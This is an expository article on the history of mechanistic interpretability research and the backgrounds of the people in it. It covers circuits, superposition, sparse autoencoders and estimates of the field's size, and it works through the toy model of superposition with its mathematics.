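# Who Staffed Mechanistic Interpretability: Physicists, Neuroscientists, Engineers and Fellowship Graduates

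## What mechanistic interpretability is and who started it

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that explains a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. A neural network is a program that is trained rather than written line by line. Engineers choose its general shape and give it a task, such as sorting photographs or writing essays, and an automatic procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers inside it until it does the task well. The resulting numbers come without any explanation. Most interpretability research around 2020 looked for a simple account of what a whole network does, whereas mechanistic interpretability starts from the small parts and their connections and tries to work out the method the network uses.

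A handful of people worked this way in 2020. By 2025 hundreds did, many of whom had trained in other fields, including physics and neuroscience. Much of their shared vocabulary goes back to *Zoom In*, an essay from OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT. In it, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) asked what researchers would see if they treated every neuron, and even every connection, as worth serious study and spent thousands of hours on the work.

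### Activations, features and circuits

They studied InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. Its units, or neurons, are arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of neurons in the previous layer by numbers called weights and adds up the results. It outputs the total if that is positive and zero otherwise, and its output for a given input is called its activation. An active neuron raises the total of a neuron in the next layer if the weight between them is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative. In *Thread*, the home page of the wider Circuits project, Cammarata, Carter and colleagues (2020) planned to go through a vision model of about 10,000 such neurons one by one.

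Some of these neurons respond to curves. *Curve Detectors*, a longer study from the same project, examines ten of them in one early layer. Each responds most to a curve at one orientation and fires less as the curve rotates away, while the neuron for a neighbouring orientation starts to fire. Together the ten cover all orientations except for a couple of gaps. Colour, brightness and texture make little difference to their response. A curve at a certain angle, which such a neuron detects, is an example of a feature, a property of the input that a network represents, usually as a direction in its activations. A direction here is a particular mixture of neurons, or in the simplest case just one neuron.

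Many of the images that most strongly activate one of these neurons show clocks, so it could be a clock detector. To check, Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations. He labelled each as a good curve, an imperfect curve, a curve facing the wrong way or no curve, and his labels agreed well with how strongly the neuron had fired. After hundreds of curves, he began to see afterimages and could no longer tell a faint curve from an illusion. The team also drew artificial curves, as visual neuroscientists do, and the best of them raised the neuron's activation as much as 24 standard deviations above its average.

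The evidence is weakest at low activations. The neuron fires in only about 11% of cases, mostly weakly, and those weak cases are hard to label. When the team weighted each activation by its size, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total. *Curve Detectors* attributes the rest to labelling errors and noisy images, which is plausible but leaves some room for doubt.

A circuit is a set of connected features or components that together carry out an identifiable computation. The layer before the ten curve detectors contains cruder curve detectors, and Olah and colleagues looked at the weights from a crude detector to a full one of the same orientation. The positive weights lie in the shape of the curve. At each point along the curve, the later neuron's activation rises if the earlier layer has detected a small piece of curve pointing the right way and falls if the piece points the opposite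 way, so a person can read the weights as a procedure for finding curves.

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) then tested the recipe by setting the weights of a small network by hand, without training. Its neurons responded to artificial curves in roughly the same way as the trained ones, across a range of sizes and orientations. This is strong evidence for this one circuit, but curve detectors are a favourable case because they sit only a few layers from the image and test curves are easy to draw. *Zoom In* made the much wider claim that the same features and circuits form in different networks, and acknowledged that its evidence for this was anecdotal.

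### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

Many neurons in InceptionV1 respond to more than one kind of thing. One responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues called such neurons polysemantic, and they were a serious problem for anyone tracing circuits. A researcher can interpret the weight between two neurons that each have one meaning. But if each neuron has five meanings, 25 possible connections share a single weight, and the researcher can't consider them separately.

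*Zoom In* explained this as superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. A layer has as many dimensions as it has neurons. In one layer of InceptionV1, a single neuron is dedicated to detecting cars and responds to windows above wheels. In the next layer, the car feature is spread across several neurons that mostly detect dogs. As long as cars and dogs do not appear together, later layers can still tell them apart, and the network needs fewer neurons.

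Because networks save neurons by using one to represent several features, researchers often couldn't understand a network by studying one neuron at a time. *Zoom In* only suggested possible remedies, such as "unfolding" a network into pure features or training networks without these polysemantic neurons.

Researchers later settled on the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns a large list of features and rewrites activations as a combination of a few of them. Suppose a layer has 500 neurons, so that every image produces 500 activations. The autoencoder learns perhaps several thousand features, and it has to rebuild each image's 500 activations by adding together only a handful of them. Under that restriction, cars and dogs tend to end up as separate features even where they share neurons. Researchers can then study the features instead of the neurons.

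*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to InceptionV1. It found more curve detectors, at orientations that the earlier neuron-by-neuron study had missed, even though curve detectors were the best-studied family of features in 2020.

### The six authors of *Zoom In*

Chris Olah, who wrote most of the essay, had begun trying to explain neurons by their weights in 2018. He has no university degree. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Who is Chris Olah?*, he grew up in Toronto and studied mathematics at the university there for about a year. In *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree* (2021), he told Rob Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he took his second year off to attend the trial of a man he knew from a community workshop. Police had raided the man's house around the time of the G20 summit in Toronto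 and mistaken hobby chemicals for explosives. The man was acquitted, and Olah spent the quiet months designing 3D printers.

In 2012 Olah won a Thiel Fellowship, which pays people under 20 to pursue their own projects outside university. About a year into it he dropped 3D printing for machine learning. Michael Nielsen was trying out material for his neural networks textbook in a Toronto seminar, and for six months or a year he treated Olah much like one of his own graduate students. Olah then wrote to laboratories uninvited and offered to give talks. He spent about a week on an email to Yoshua Bengio, a leading neural-network researcher in Montreal. Bengio accepted him as a doctoral student, but Olah never took up the place. After Olah gave a talk at Google, Jeff Dean offered him an internship, which lasted two years. He stayed at Google Brain, the company's deep-learning group, for three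 or four years in all (accounts differ) and moved to OpenAI in 2018 to lead its interpretability team.

Olah had no degree, but he got a fair part of what a doctorate provides from a mentor, over most of a year, and from a long apprenticeship at Google. He told Wiblin that the fellowship's stamp of approval had mattered more than its $100,000, and that almost everyone who asks him whether to go to university should go. He said his own advantage was a combination of skills. He was neither the best illustrator nor the most knowledgeable machine-learning researcher, but for a while he may have been the best in the world at doing both.

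Shan Carter's field was data visualization. Nielsen (2017) announced in *Distill* that Carter and Olah, both then at Google Brain, would edit a new journal, and credited both with long experience of making explanatory and visual material. Carter, Olah and Ludwig Schubert, half of the team behind OpenAI's circuits essay *Zoom In*, had published together two years before it. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018), which they wrote with others, presented visual tools for looking inside an image network. For the circuits work, Schubert analysed neurons that respond where fine detail meets blur, often at the edge of an object against an unfocused background.

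Gabriel Goh came from mathematics. The Mathematics Genealogy Project lists his 2017 doctorate from the University of California, Davis, with a thesis on optimization, the study of how to find the best value of a function. Training a neural network is an optimization problem. Goh built on Olah's first attempts and found the earliest of what the team called motifs, patterns of connection that recur in many circuits.

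Cammarata then continued the work by tracing larger and deeper circuits. He also did the detailed research on curve detectors and made the link to systems biology, from which the team borrowed the idea of a motif. Michael Petrov built software infrastructure. *Zoom In* lists each author's contributions to the research but not their earlier careers, so it doesn't show where Cammarata and Petrov trained.

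This record doesn't identify any of the six as a neuroscientist, though the essay draws on neuroscience throughout. They learned the neuroscience largely through conversation. They thank a long list of neuroscientists for passing on methodological lessons, and single out Brian Wandell, who pressed them in 2019 about tuning curves (graphs of how a neuron's response changes as the stimulus changes) and about studying neurons in families. The team had software expertise from the beginning, and Carter, Petrov, Schubert and Cammarata all built tools that the research depended on.

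### *Distill* and the departure for Anthropic

*Distill* launched in March 2017 as an online journal of machine-learning research. Its articles combined text with code and diagrams that the reader could manipulate. This format suited research in which much of the evidence was pictures, and the journal gave such research the standing of a formal publication. By August 2018, it had published only 12 papers but had drawn more than a million readers (Distill, 2018). Its editors held up Goh's explanation of momentum, a method for speeding up training, as one of their model articles. Goh was writing for Olah and Carter's journal three years before he co-wrote *Zoom In* with them, though whether the journal led him to the circuits team is not on record.

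*Distill*'s editors were unpaid, and they taught as much as they edited. Few researchers had the design skills that an article needed, so an editor might spend 20 to 80 hours helping with a single submission. The Circuits thread, which opened with *Zoom In*, was a running series of short articles and outside commentary. Anyone interested could join the discussion on the journal's open Slack, a group chat service. The Slack had more than 600 members by January 2021, according to *Curve Circuits*, but since anyone could join, that number is a better measure of interest than of research activity.

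By then the founding group had begun to break up. Olah left OpenAI in December 2020 with several colleagues, including Dario Amodei, a friend since Amodei was a graduate student. Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes their departure to concerns about AI safety. In 2021 they founded Anthropic, where Olah started an interpretability team that soon moved from image models to language models.

The others did not all move together. Goh kept publishing, and ML Anthology's *Goh, Gabriel* lists him on a sparse-autoencoder paper at a 2025 conference. Cammarata had left OpenAI too by August 2024, since *Goodfire raises $7M seed* (Deng, 2024) describes him as formerly of the company.

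The journal went on hiatus in July 2021, soon after the split, and Olah and Cammarata helped to draft the announcement (Distill, 2021). Its volunteers were burnt out. They had been coaching authors whose work they then had to accept or reject, and they had come to see feedback and mentorship as the journal's largest function behind the scenes. They thought a journal was a poor way to provide this help, because the advice often arrived after an article's foundations were set. In about seven months, OpenAI's circuits work had lost its leader and the main place where outsiders could learn how to do it.

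### Landmark dates

Six dates come up repeatedly in histories of the field. Anthropic produced the work behind the last five, so the list leaves out a good deal of research done elsewhere.

- **March 2020:** *Zoom In* sets out features, circuits and superposition, using a vision model.
- **December 2021:** *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* carries the approach over to very small language models. A transformer is the type of network behind today's chatbots.
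- **September 2022:** *Toy Models of Superposition* reproduces superposition in toy models, networks small and simple enough to analyse fully.
- **October 2023:** *Towards Monosemanticity* uses a sparse autoencoder to extract thousands of readable features from a language model with a single layer.
- **May 2024:** *Scaling Monosemanticity* does the same for Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and extracts millions of features.
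- **March 2025:** *Circuit Tracing* and its companion *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* follow chains of features through Claude 3.5 Haiku as it answers individual prompts.

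## How many people worked in the field and what they had done before

Nobody keeps a register of mechanistic interpretability researchers. Published figures for 2024 and 2025 range from about 50 people to more than 600, partly because the field grew and partly because some sources counted paid jobs while others counted people at a meeting. Counts of papers give different numbers again.

### Estimates of the field's size

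The lowest figure comes from one of the field's main employers. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (April 2024), Olah, Carter and three colleagues estimated that there were "perhaps 50 full time positions" in the field. Their own team of 17 held about a third of them. They were well placed to guess because they were recruiting from the same small pool, but they did not list employers or explain which jobs they counted. It isn't clear whether they included doctoral students, and they presumably left out people who studied circuits in the evenings after another job.

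In September 2025, McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* listed about 70 organisations doing technical AI safety research and estimated the number of full-time equivalents at each (two half-time researchers make one). Ten of the organisations were listed under interpretability, with a combined estimate of 122 full-time equivalents. Anthropic had 40 of these, the start-up Goodfire 29, Transluce 15, David Bau's research group 12, and the other six organisations 26 between them.

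That total could be too high or too low. McAleese gave each organisation a single category. Google DeepMind, where Neel Nanda runs a mechanistic interpretability team, is listed under miscellaneous safety research with 30 people, and OpenAI is listed under language-model safety with 15, so the 122 includes nobody from either company. But the 40 at Anthropic seem to cover its safety researchers in general, and some of them work on other things. For each organisation, McAleese looked at staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, then made what the post calls "an intuitive guess".

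Some readers of the post thought its numbers were too low. One was surprised by how few people it listed at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Another noticed that McAleese's figures for past years had risen since an earlier version of the analysis, and suggested that the current ones might be 50 to 100% too low. McAleese attributed the rise to a longer list of organisations and a simpler model, which assumes that each organisation had as many staff when it opened as it has now. The data therefore can't be used to trace the field's growth year by year.

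Even so, the growth after April 2024 looks real. Six of the ten interpretability organisations date from 2024, and 57 of the 122 people work at those six. Many of those jobs are unlikely to have existed when Anthropic made its estimate.

Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours gave a rougher estimate when introducing a 2025 interview with Nanda, saying the field had grown from probably a handful of people five years earlier to potentially hundreds. He was counting everyone "involved", whether or not they had a job in the field. Adding Google DeepMind, OpenAI and more of the universities to McAleese's 122, a total in the low hundreds seems about right for 2025.

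Attendance figures are higher. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno, in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, report that more than 600 people came to the mechanistic interpretability workshop at NeurIPS 2025, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. The figure appears in a proposal for another workshop, where a large audience helped their case, but there is no particular reason to doubt it. Like the membership of the Circuits Slack group, it mostly measures interest. It may include conference attendees who came out of curiosity, and it leaves out full-time researchers who weren't there.

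### Counts of papers

Submissions to the same series of workshops have grown even faster. *An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee, 2026) reports 143 submissions in 2024, 320 in 2025 and 801 in 2026. The number of researchers almost certainly did not grow by a factor of 2.5 in the seven months between the last two workshops.

Part of the increase came from people writing more papers each. Single-author papers rose from about 9% of submissions in 2024 to 24% in 2026. The share from people who were first author of more than one submission rose from 6% to 19%, and one person was first author of six. Both kinds of paper scored higher than average on a detector of AI-written text. The chairs rejected 59 of the 801 submissions before review, for incomprehensible abstracts or invented references. They think AI tools probably explain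 much of the growth, alongside a real expansion of the field, but they did not try to separate the two. Most papers still have several authors, so 801 submissions could come from more or fewer than 801 people.

Counts limited to stricter venues are much smaller. In *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) sorted the main-programme papers of five leading AI conferences by topic. They found 100 on mechanistic interpretability in 2025, about half a percent of that year's 19,800. Software assigned the topics from titles and keywords, so it could have missed mechanistic interpretability papers that used other terms.

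*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports the narrowest count. A search of Scopus, a database of academic publications, for the exact phrase "mechanistic interpretability" found 3 publications from 2022, 9 from 2023 and 23 from 2024. The search probably missed Anthropic's best-known papers of those years, which the company released on its own website. All these counts rise, but only the job estimates give much indication of how many people made a living from the research.

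### What Olah said about his team

In July 2023 Olah advertised openings on Anthropic's interpretability team and wrote that most of its members had come from careers in other fields. He named physics, mathematics, biology, neuroscience, data visualization and software engineering.

He was recruiting, and he wanted people from those fields to apply. He told them not to let a lack of experience put them off, but he asked for some serious engagement with the subject, such as having replicated a published result. He gave no numbers, so biology could be on the list because of a single biologist. Anthropic's team page, as of November 2026, gives neither a headcount nor its members' earlier fields, so it can't be used to update his statement.

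Olah listed physics first among six fields but did not say that it supplied the most people, so his claim is also weaker than the common picture of a field full of physicists. That picture has some basis at Anthropic, where three of the seven founders hold doctorates in physics. But this describes only the company's founders, and most of its staff do not work on interpretability.

### Sorting the authors of two papers

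Two of Anthropic's sparse-autoencoder papers offer a partial check because they list everyone who contributed. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) lists 24 authors, and *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) lists 26. Twelve people are on both lists, so the two papers have 38 different authors in total.

The table sorts people by the last field they worked in before interpretability, where that is publicly stated. A physicist who became a machine-learning engineer and then moved to interpretability counts only under machine learning. People who did interpretability elsewhere before joining Anthropic count under the field they worked in before interpretability.

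| Last field before interpretability | Bricken and colleagues, October 2023 | Templeton and colleagues, May 2024 | Different people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning, research or engineering | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Physics and astronomy | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Data visualization | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AI policy | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Unclassified | 19 | 21 | 32 |
| Total | 24 | 26 | 38 |

Only six people have been classified by background. The physicist among them is Adam Jermyn, who worked on the physics of stars until 2022, according to the Simons Foundation's *Adam Jermyn, Ph.D*. Jermyn's doctorate is in astronomy, but the Hertz Foundation's *Adam Jermyn, PhD* describes research on statistical and fluid mechanics, so physics is a fair label. Carter came from data visualization and Olah from machine learning. Andy Jones is an engineer who built much of Anthropic's early software for reinforcement learning, a way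 of training models with rewards.

The rule about double backgrounds applies to the other two. Tom Henighan studied physics at Stanford and then went into machine learning, including research at OpenAI on how models improve with size. Amanda Askell is a philosopher who had worked on OpenAI's policy team. Both classifications are less certain than the others because they rest partly on LLMpeople's *Anthropic*, an error-prone third-party directory. Classifying people by their first training instead would move Henighan to physics and Askell to philosophy, making two of the six physicists.

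The other 32 are unclassified. Many have probably described their careers in public, and a fuller search would move them to other rows. Hoagy Cunningham, for example, is well known in the field but still unclassified. Before appearing on the 2024 list, Cunningham had co-written a parallel study, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024). Cunningham therefore worked in interpretability before the Anthropic paper, but Cunningham's earlier field is unknown.

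The table has too many gaps to test Olah's statement well. It confirms that people came from physics and data visualization, and Jones could count towards software engineering. It doesn't show whether anyone came from mathematics, biology or neuroscience, or whether "most" of the team had come from other fields.

### Who the lists include and leave out

Classifying all 38 would still not describe Olah's team exactly. When Templeton and colleagues published, the team had 18 members and the paper had 26 authors, so at least eight authors belonged to other teams. Jones, who moved between projects as the company needed, may have been one of them.

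The earlier paper has a similar mixture. Its contribution statement credits at least eight of the 24 authors only with infrastructure, data or general support. For instance, one imported a standard dataset, and four share a single entry for operational help, labelling features and comments on the draft. Of the other 16, 11 are still unclassified. Helpers like these probably raise the share of engineers on the author lists and lower the share of physicists and other scientists, since much of their work was software.

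Who gets included in the author lists is also a little arbitrary. The citation that Bricken and colleagues recommend has a 25th name, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who isn't in the byline but is thanked at the end.

Author lists also miss people who left early. Nanda had worked under Olah at Anthropic, but by October 2023 he was an outside researcher, and he contributed to the first paper only by publishing a replication of its main results. He isn't counted as an author, although he did much to build the field. Nelson Elhage, who was first author on *Toy Models of Superposition* a year earlier, isn't on either list. The lists show who was at the company when two large projects finished, and the people who started the research there may have had a different mix of backgrounds.

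The largest bias is that every author worked at Anthropic. The company had about a third of the jobs in its own 2024 estimate and about a third of the interpretability total in McAleese's figures for 2025. The rest of the field worked for employers that may have hired quite differently. University groups, for example, recruit mainly through graduate programmes and would probably have fewer people in the middle of a second career.

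### The picture of a field full of physicists

The two author lists neither support this picture nor rule it out. If each person is classified by their last field, between 1 and 33 of the 38 were physicists. Physicists would be a majority only if at least 19 of the 32 unclassified people had come straight from physics. That seems unlikely, because Olah named five other fields and many of the authors contributed software, but nobody has shown it to be false.

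Physicists may have seemed more numerous than they were because the two people known to have trained in physics both had prominent roles. Jermyn was one of five core contributors to the 2023 paper and one of the three people who drafted most of it, and Henighan led the sparse-autoencoder project for both papers. Many of the engineers who made the experiments possible were less visible, appearing only in the middle of a long list of names.

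## Physicists and the use of toy models

Adam Jermyn and Tom Henighan, the two authors known to have trained in physics, both went on to work with toy models. Physicists learn this approach early: build the simplest system that shows an effect and solve it as completely as possible before returning to the real system.

### Routes out of physics

Jermyn's website lists a physics degree from Caltech in 2015, a doctorate in astronomy from Cambridge in 2018 and a year at the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics in Santa Barbara. From 2019 to 2022 he was a fellow at the Flatiron Institute in New York. According to the Simons Foundation, he studied convection and turbulence in stars there and worked on software for computing how stars evolve. He then became an independent researcher in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and by July 2023 he was at Anthropic. The Hertz Foundation, which awarded him a fellowship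 in 2015, says his work on materials, biology and stars all concerns how simple systems come to behave in complicated ways.

Tom Henighan studied engineering physics at Ohio State University, spent a year on biophysics in Delft and finished a Stanford doctorate in 2016, according to his own page, *Tom Henighan*. His thesis was on phonons, the collective vibrations of atoms in a solid, which he measured with an X-ray laser. He also took machine-learning courses at Stanford, and for one in 2015 he and a co-author predicted votes in the House of Representatives from party and campaign contributions. He worked as an engineer at the start-up Beehive AI before joining OpenAI's safety team in July 2019, according to The Org's *Tom Henighan*.

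At OpenAI, Henighan worked on scaling laws, formulas for how a language model's error falls as the model, its training data and the computing power grow. The error followed power laws, some of which held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Power laws are common in physics, so this was a good place for a physicist to start. In January 2021 he moved to Anthropic as one of its first employees, where he helped build the computing infrastructure and worked on interpretability. When he co-authored an interpretability paper that December, he had been out of physics for more than two years.

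Dan Foreman-Mackey moved later, after a much longer career. *Dan Foreman-Mackey's CV* lists a physics doctorate from New York University in 2015, seven years at the Flatiron Institute from 2017, a job at Google DeepMind in 2024 and one at Anthropic from 2025. The Simons Foundation's *Daniel Foreman-Mackey, Ph.D* describes his research on new statistical methods for finding planets around other stars, and he wrote widely used software for this work. He overlapped with Jermyn at Flatiron, and they co-wrote a 2022 paper on the magnetic fields of stars. There is no record of whether Jermyn had any part in his move. His title at Anthropic, member of technical staff, doesn't show whether he works on interpretability.

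Physicists also entered the field outside Anthropic, including in Max Tegmark's group at MIT and at the research organisations Timaeus and Simplex. Stefan Heimersheim, like Jermyn, has a Cambridge doctorate in astronomy. He worked on interpretability at Apollo Research before joining FAR.AI, and his staff page there also lists him as an organiser of the 2025 NeurIPS workshop.

Physicists were at Anthropic from the start. A remark in Olah's July 2023 hiring thread referred to the three founders with physics doctorates, who appear to be Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Dario Amodei. Kaplan spent 15 years as a theoretical physicist, according to the Hertz Foundation's *Jared Kaplan*, and NeuronFeed's *Sam McCandlish* lists a doctorate in theoretical physics from Stanford. Amodei could equally count as a neuroscientist. The Hertz Foundation's *Dario Amodei* lists graduate study in physics and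 biophysics at Princeton, but his thesis was about recording the electrical activity of neural circuits.

### A network with known features

All three founders and Henighan are among the 16 people who wrote *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which presents the field's best-known toy model. *Zoom In* had proposed superposition to explain neurons in a real network, where nobody knew the true list of features. Elhage, Hume and colleagues made up the features themselves, then trained a very small network to compress them into fewer dimensions than there were features and recover them.

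The whole network fits in one line:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here x is a list of n numbers, one for each feature. W is a table of weights that turns x into a shorter list of m numbers, and Wᵀ, the same table with its rows and columns swapped, expands that list back to n numbers. Each column of W is the direction in which the network stores one feature. The bias b adds a constant to each output, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. The output x′ should match x as closely as possible.

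In the artificial data, each feature is zero most of the time and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x′, with more weight on features the researchers marked as important.

In one experiment, a network had to store 20 features in five dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. A version without the ReLU stored the five most important features and dropped the other 15, however rarely the features were active. With the ReLU, the network did the same when every feature was always active. As the features became rarer, it stored more than five by letting them overlap. The less important features overlapped first, usually in pairs that pointed in exactly opposite directions. Because Elhage and colleagues had chosen all 20 features, they could read directly from the weights which ones shared a dimension.

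### Two features in one dimension

The smallest version has two features and one dimension, and is simple enough to work through by hand. Each feature is active with probability p, independently of the other, and both matter equally. An active feature takes a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

One option is to store both features, with W = (1, −1) and b = 0. The network keeps a single number, the first feature minus the second. If the first feature is 0.6 and the second is 0, the stored number is 0.6. The outputs before the ReLU are 0.6 and −0.6, and the ReLU turns the second into 0, so both are correct. The network also recovers both features when only the second is active. Without the ReLU, the second output would stay at −0.6, which is why a purely linear network gains nothing from storing two features in one number.

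Errors occur only when both features are active. If their values are 0.6 and 0.2, the stored number is 0.4 and the outputs are 0.4 and 0. Each output is off by 0.2, the smaller of the two values. The square of the smaller of two such random values averages 1/6, so the total squared error across both outputs averages 1/3. Both features are active with probability p², so the overall average is p²/3.

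The alternative is to store the first feature perfectly and always guess the second feature's mean, p/2. The loss is then the variance of the second feature, p/3 − p²/4.

| Probability p that a feature is active | Cost of storing both | Cost of storing one and guessing the other |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0033 | 0.0308 |
| 0.5 | 0.0833 | 0.1042 |
| 0.9 | 0.2700 | 0.0975 |

Of these two solutions, sharing has the lower loss whenever p is below 4/7. At p = 0.1, both features are active in only one in a hundred examples, and the loss from sharing is about a ninth of the loss from the other solution.

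The threshold depends on the features' relative importance. If errors on the second feature count only a tenth as much, sharing is better only when p is below 0.16, because representing the minor feature can cause errors on the more important one.

Tom McGrath, then at DeepMind, exactly solved a version of this case without the bias and found an arrangement that the Anthropic team had not considered. When features are common and both are important, the two weights can be nearly equal, at about 0.71 each. The network then stores only the sum of the features, so they can't be distinguished. When the features are equally important, this arrangement also has a loss of p/3 − p²/4, so the threshold stays at 4/7.

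### Phase changes and regular shapes

At 4/7 the two losses are equal, and the value of the second weight that gives the lowest loss jumps from 0 to −1. Elhage and colleagues called such jumps phase changes, after the way ice turns to water at a definite temperature. They plotted them on a diagram like the one physicists use for the states of water, with the rarity of the features on one axis and the importance of the second feature on the other. At each point they trained ten small networks, discarded the worst and averaged the rest. The resulting diagram broadly matched one they had calculated from the exact losses.

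In McGrath's solution, the best weights change gradually from one arrangement to another in one part of the map, which explains a blurry region in the trained networks. The jump between the opposite weights and the nearly equal ones does appear to be sudden.

More elaborate structure appeared with 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions. The team defined the share of a dimension that feature i receives as

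Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

The numerator measures how strongly the network stores the feature. The denominator adds up how far every feature, including this one, lies along the same direction (Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1). A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1, and each feature in an opposite pair scores 1/(1 + 1), or 1/2.

Feature scores could fall anywhere between 0 and 1, but they clustered at a few fractions. Three features arranged as a triangle in two dimensions each scored 2/3, four at the corners of a tetrahedron each scored 3/4, and five in a pentagon each scored 2/5. Eight features in three dimensions each scored 3/8 when they sat at the corners of a square antiprism, which is a cube with one face twisted.

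The antiprism is a known solution to the Thomson problem, the problem of how charges that repel one another settle on a sphere. When features are rare, the main penalty in training is for overlap between pairs of directions, so the directions spread out much as charges do. Henighan and Olah later added that the shapes were often cleaner when more features had to fit in the same space, an effect they called "pressure".

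Researchers were still working on this small network four years later. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) proves that if a network uses all its capacity, its features must separate into groups, each spread evenly through its own dimensions. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) reports that narrow networks can drop some features entirely, even when all features are alike, while wide networks store every feature.

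### How much the physicists contributed

Physicists did not do most of the work credited in "Toy Models of Superposition", although the paper draws heavily on physics. Olah suggested the model, and Nelson Elhage ran the first experiments. Elhage also noticed that the features gathered at particular fractions, and he investigated the shapes with Nicholas Schiefer. Martin Wattenberg of Harvard introduced the exact calculation behind the map.

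Kaplan saw the value of studying two features in one dimension, as Wattenberg did independently, and proposed sorting the network's error by how many features are active at once. If active features are rare, examples with two of them are rarer still, and examples with three can almost be ignored. In the worked example, this sorting immediately shows that sharing a dimension adds no error until both features are active together. Physicists often simplify hard problems this way, by ordering terms in powers of a small quantity. Henighan was one of 13 authors credited with developing the theory in conversation, but the credit doesn't specify what he added.

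Physics training helped with the analysis and probably made this style of work feel natural to several authors. It wasn't required, since the person who proposed the model had no degree in any subject.

Jermyn entered the field through the toy model. He discussed its mathematics with the team before publication and repeated several of the experiments on his own. Two months later, he, Schiefer and Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022), in which they looked for ways to give each neuron a single meaning. Training can reach several different solutions with similar error, and they found that a moderately negative bias led it to solutions where more neurons had a single meaning, without reducing accuracy. Adding neurons also helped but required more computing.

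The original experiments used unlimited fresh data, whereas real training sets are finite. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained the toy network on a limited set of examples and studied when it memorised them instead of learning the features.

### Henighan on useful wrong theories

Henighan did not assume that superposition was true. In a note in Anthropic's April 2024 updates, he compared it with caloric, a weightless fluid that scientists once believed heat was made of. Caloric supposedly repelled itself, so it would flow from a hot object, where it was crowded, into a cold one. The theory explained many of the measurements of the time. Henighan invited readers to design an experiment that would have disproved it, which is surprisingly hard without already knowing that heat is the motion of particles.

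The caloric theory of heat was wrong, but it produced lasting results. Sadi Carnot used it in 1824 to work out the principle behind heat engines, and his work led to the second law of thermodynamics. The theory also provided a correction to Newton's figure for the speed of sound. Henighan thought the superposition hypothesis "may very well be" disproved one day, but argued that it could still yield practical safety methods and some lasting understanding.

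The comparison is a sensible defence of working with a doubtful theory, but historians remember caloric partly because it proved useful. Researchers can't tell in advance from the comparison whether superposition, if wrong, would be useful in the same way or lead nowhere. Henighan did say that researchers should look for experiments that could prove their theories wrong. Toy models are weak here because they can show that superposition is possible, but researchers have to study real networks to learn whether it is common.

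### Whether toy results carry over

Critics can fairly object that a toy model contains whatever its designers put into it. Elhage and colleagues, for example, chose data made of separate, rare features, then found that their network stored them that way. They acknowledged this risk, and while they expected superposition to occur in real networks, they were much less sure about the geometry, which they thought looked almost "too elegant to be true".

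Jermyn and four colleagues tried to move one step up from toy models by explaining networks trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits that even a tiny network can learn to recognise. Their networks had one to three layers of 16 to 64 neurons, and they expected these to be easier to explain than a language model. The team gave up and moved to language models instead, and Anthropic published their account of why in January 2024.

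They had used sparse autoencoders and similar methods to look for features, and many of the results seemed readable. For example, several features might correspond to different ways of drawing a 0, each raising the network's score for that digit. But the team found no features for loops, edges or other parts of digits. They also could not show that the templates were the network's real features rather than clusters of similar images. To reconstruct the activations accurately, they needed either about as many features as images or many features active at once. They had hoped the error would abruptly stop improving at some number of features, suggesting the true total, but it did not.

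This failure counts against the physicist's habit of starting with the simplest case, since larger language models proved easier to make progress on. It is weaker evidence against superposition. Jermyn and colleagues suggested that superposition might have made the digit networks hard to interpret, or that very small networks might not form clear concepts, but their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

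The same set of notes contains a more direct warning that results from toy models may not carry over to language models. Brian Chen and Olah described a small language model they had trained to keep most of its neurons inactive, hoping to give each neuron one meaning. One neuron still responded to three unrelated kinds of word, and the model told them apart by combining that neuron with information held elsewhere in the network. Jermyn's toy networks had suggested that neurons might each have one meaning without the network performing worse. He had used a different method, so Chen and Olah's finding doesn't refute his result, but in their language model the overlap had moved somewhere harder to study.

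A more recent criticism is that the toy model's triangles and pentagons don't explain the geometry of real language models, where features with related meanings often form clusters and the months of the year lie in a circle. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, traced the difference to the data. They kept the same kind of network but replaced the artificial features with the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia text, leaving out very common ones such as prepositions. Each example recorded which of these words appeared in a passage.

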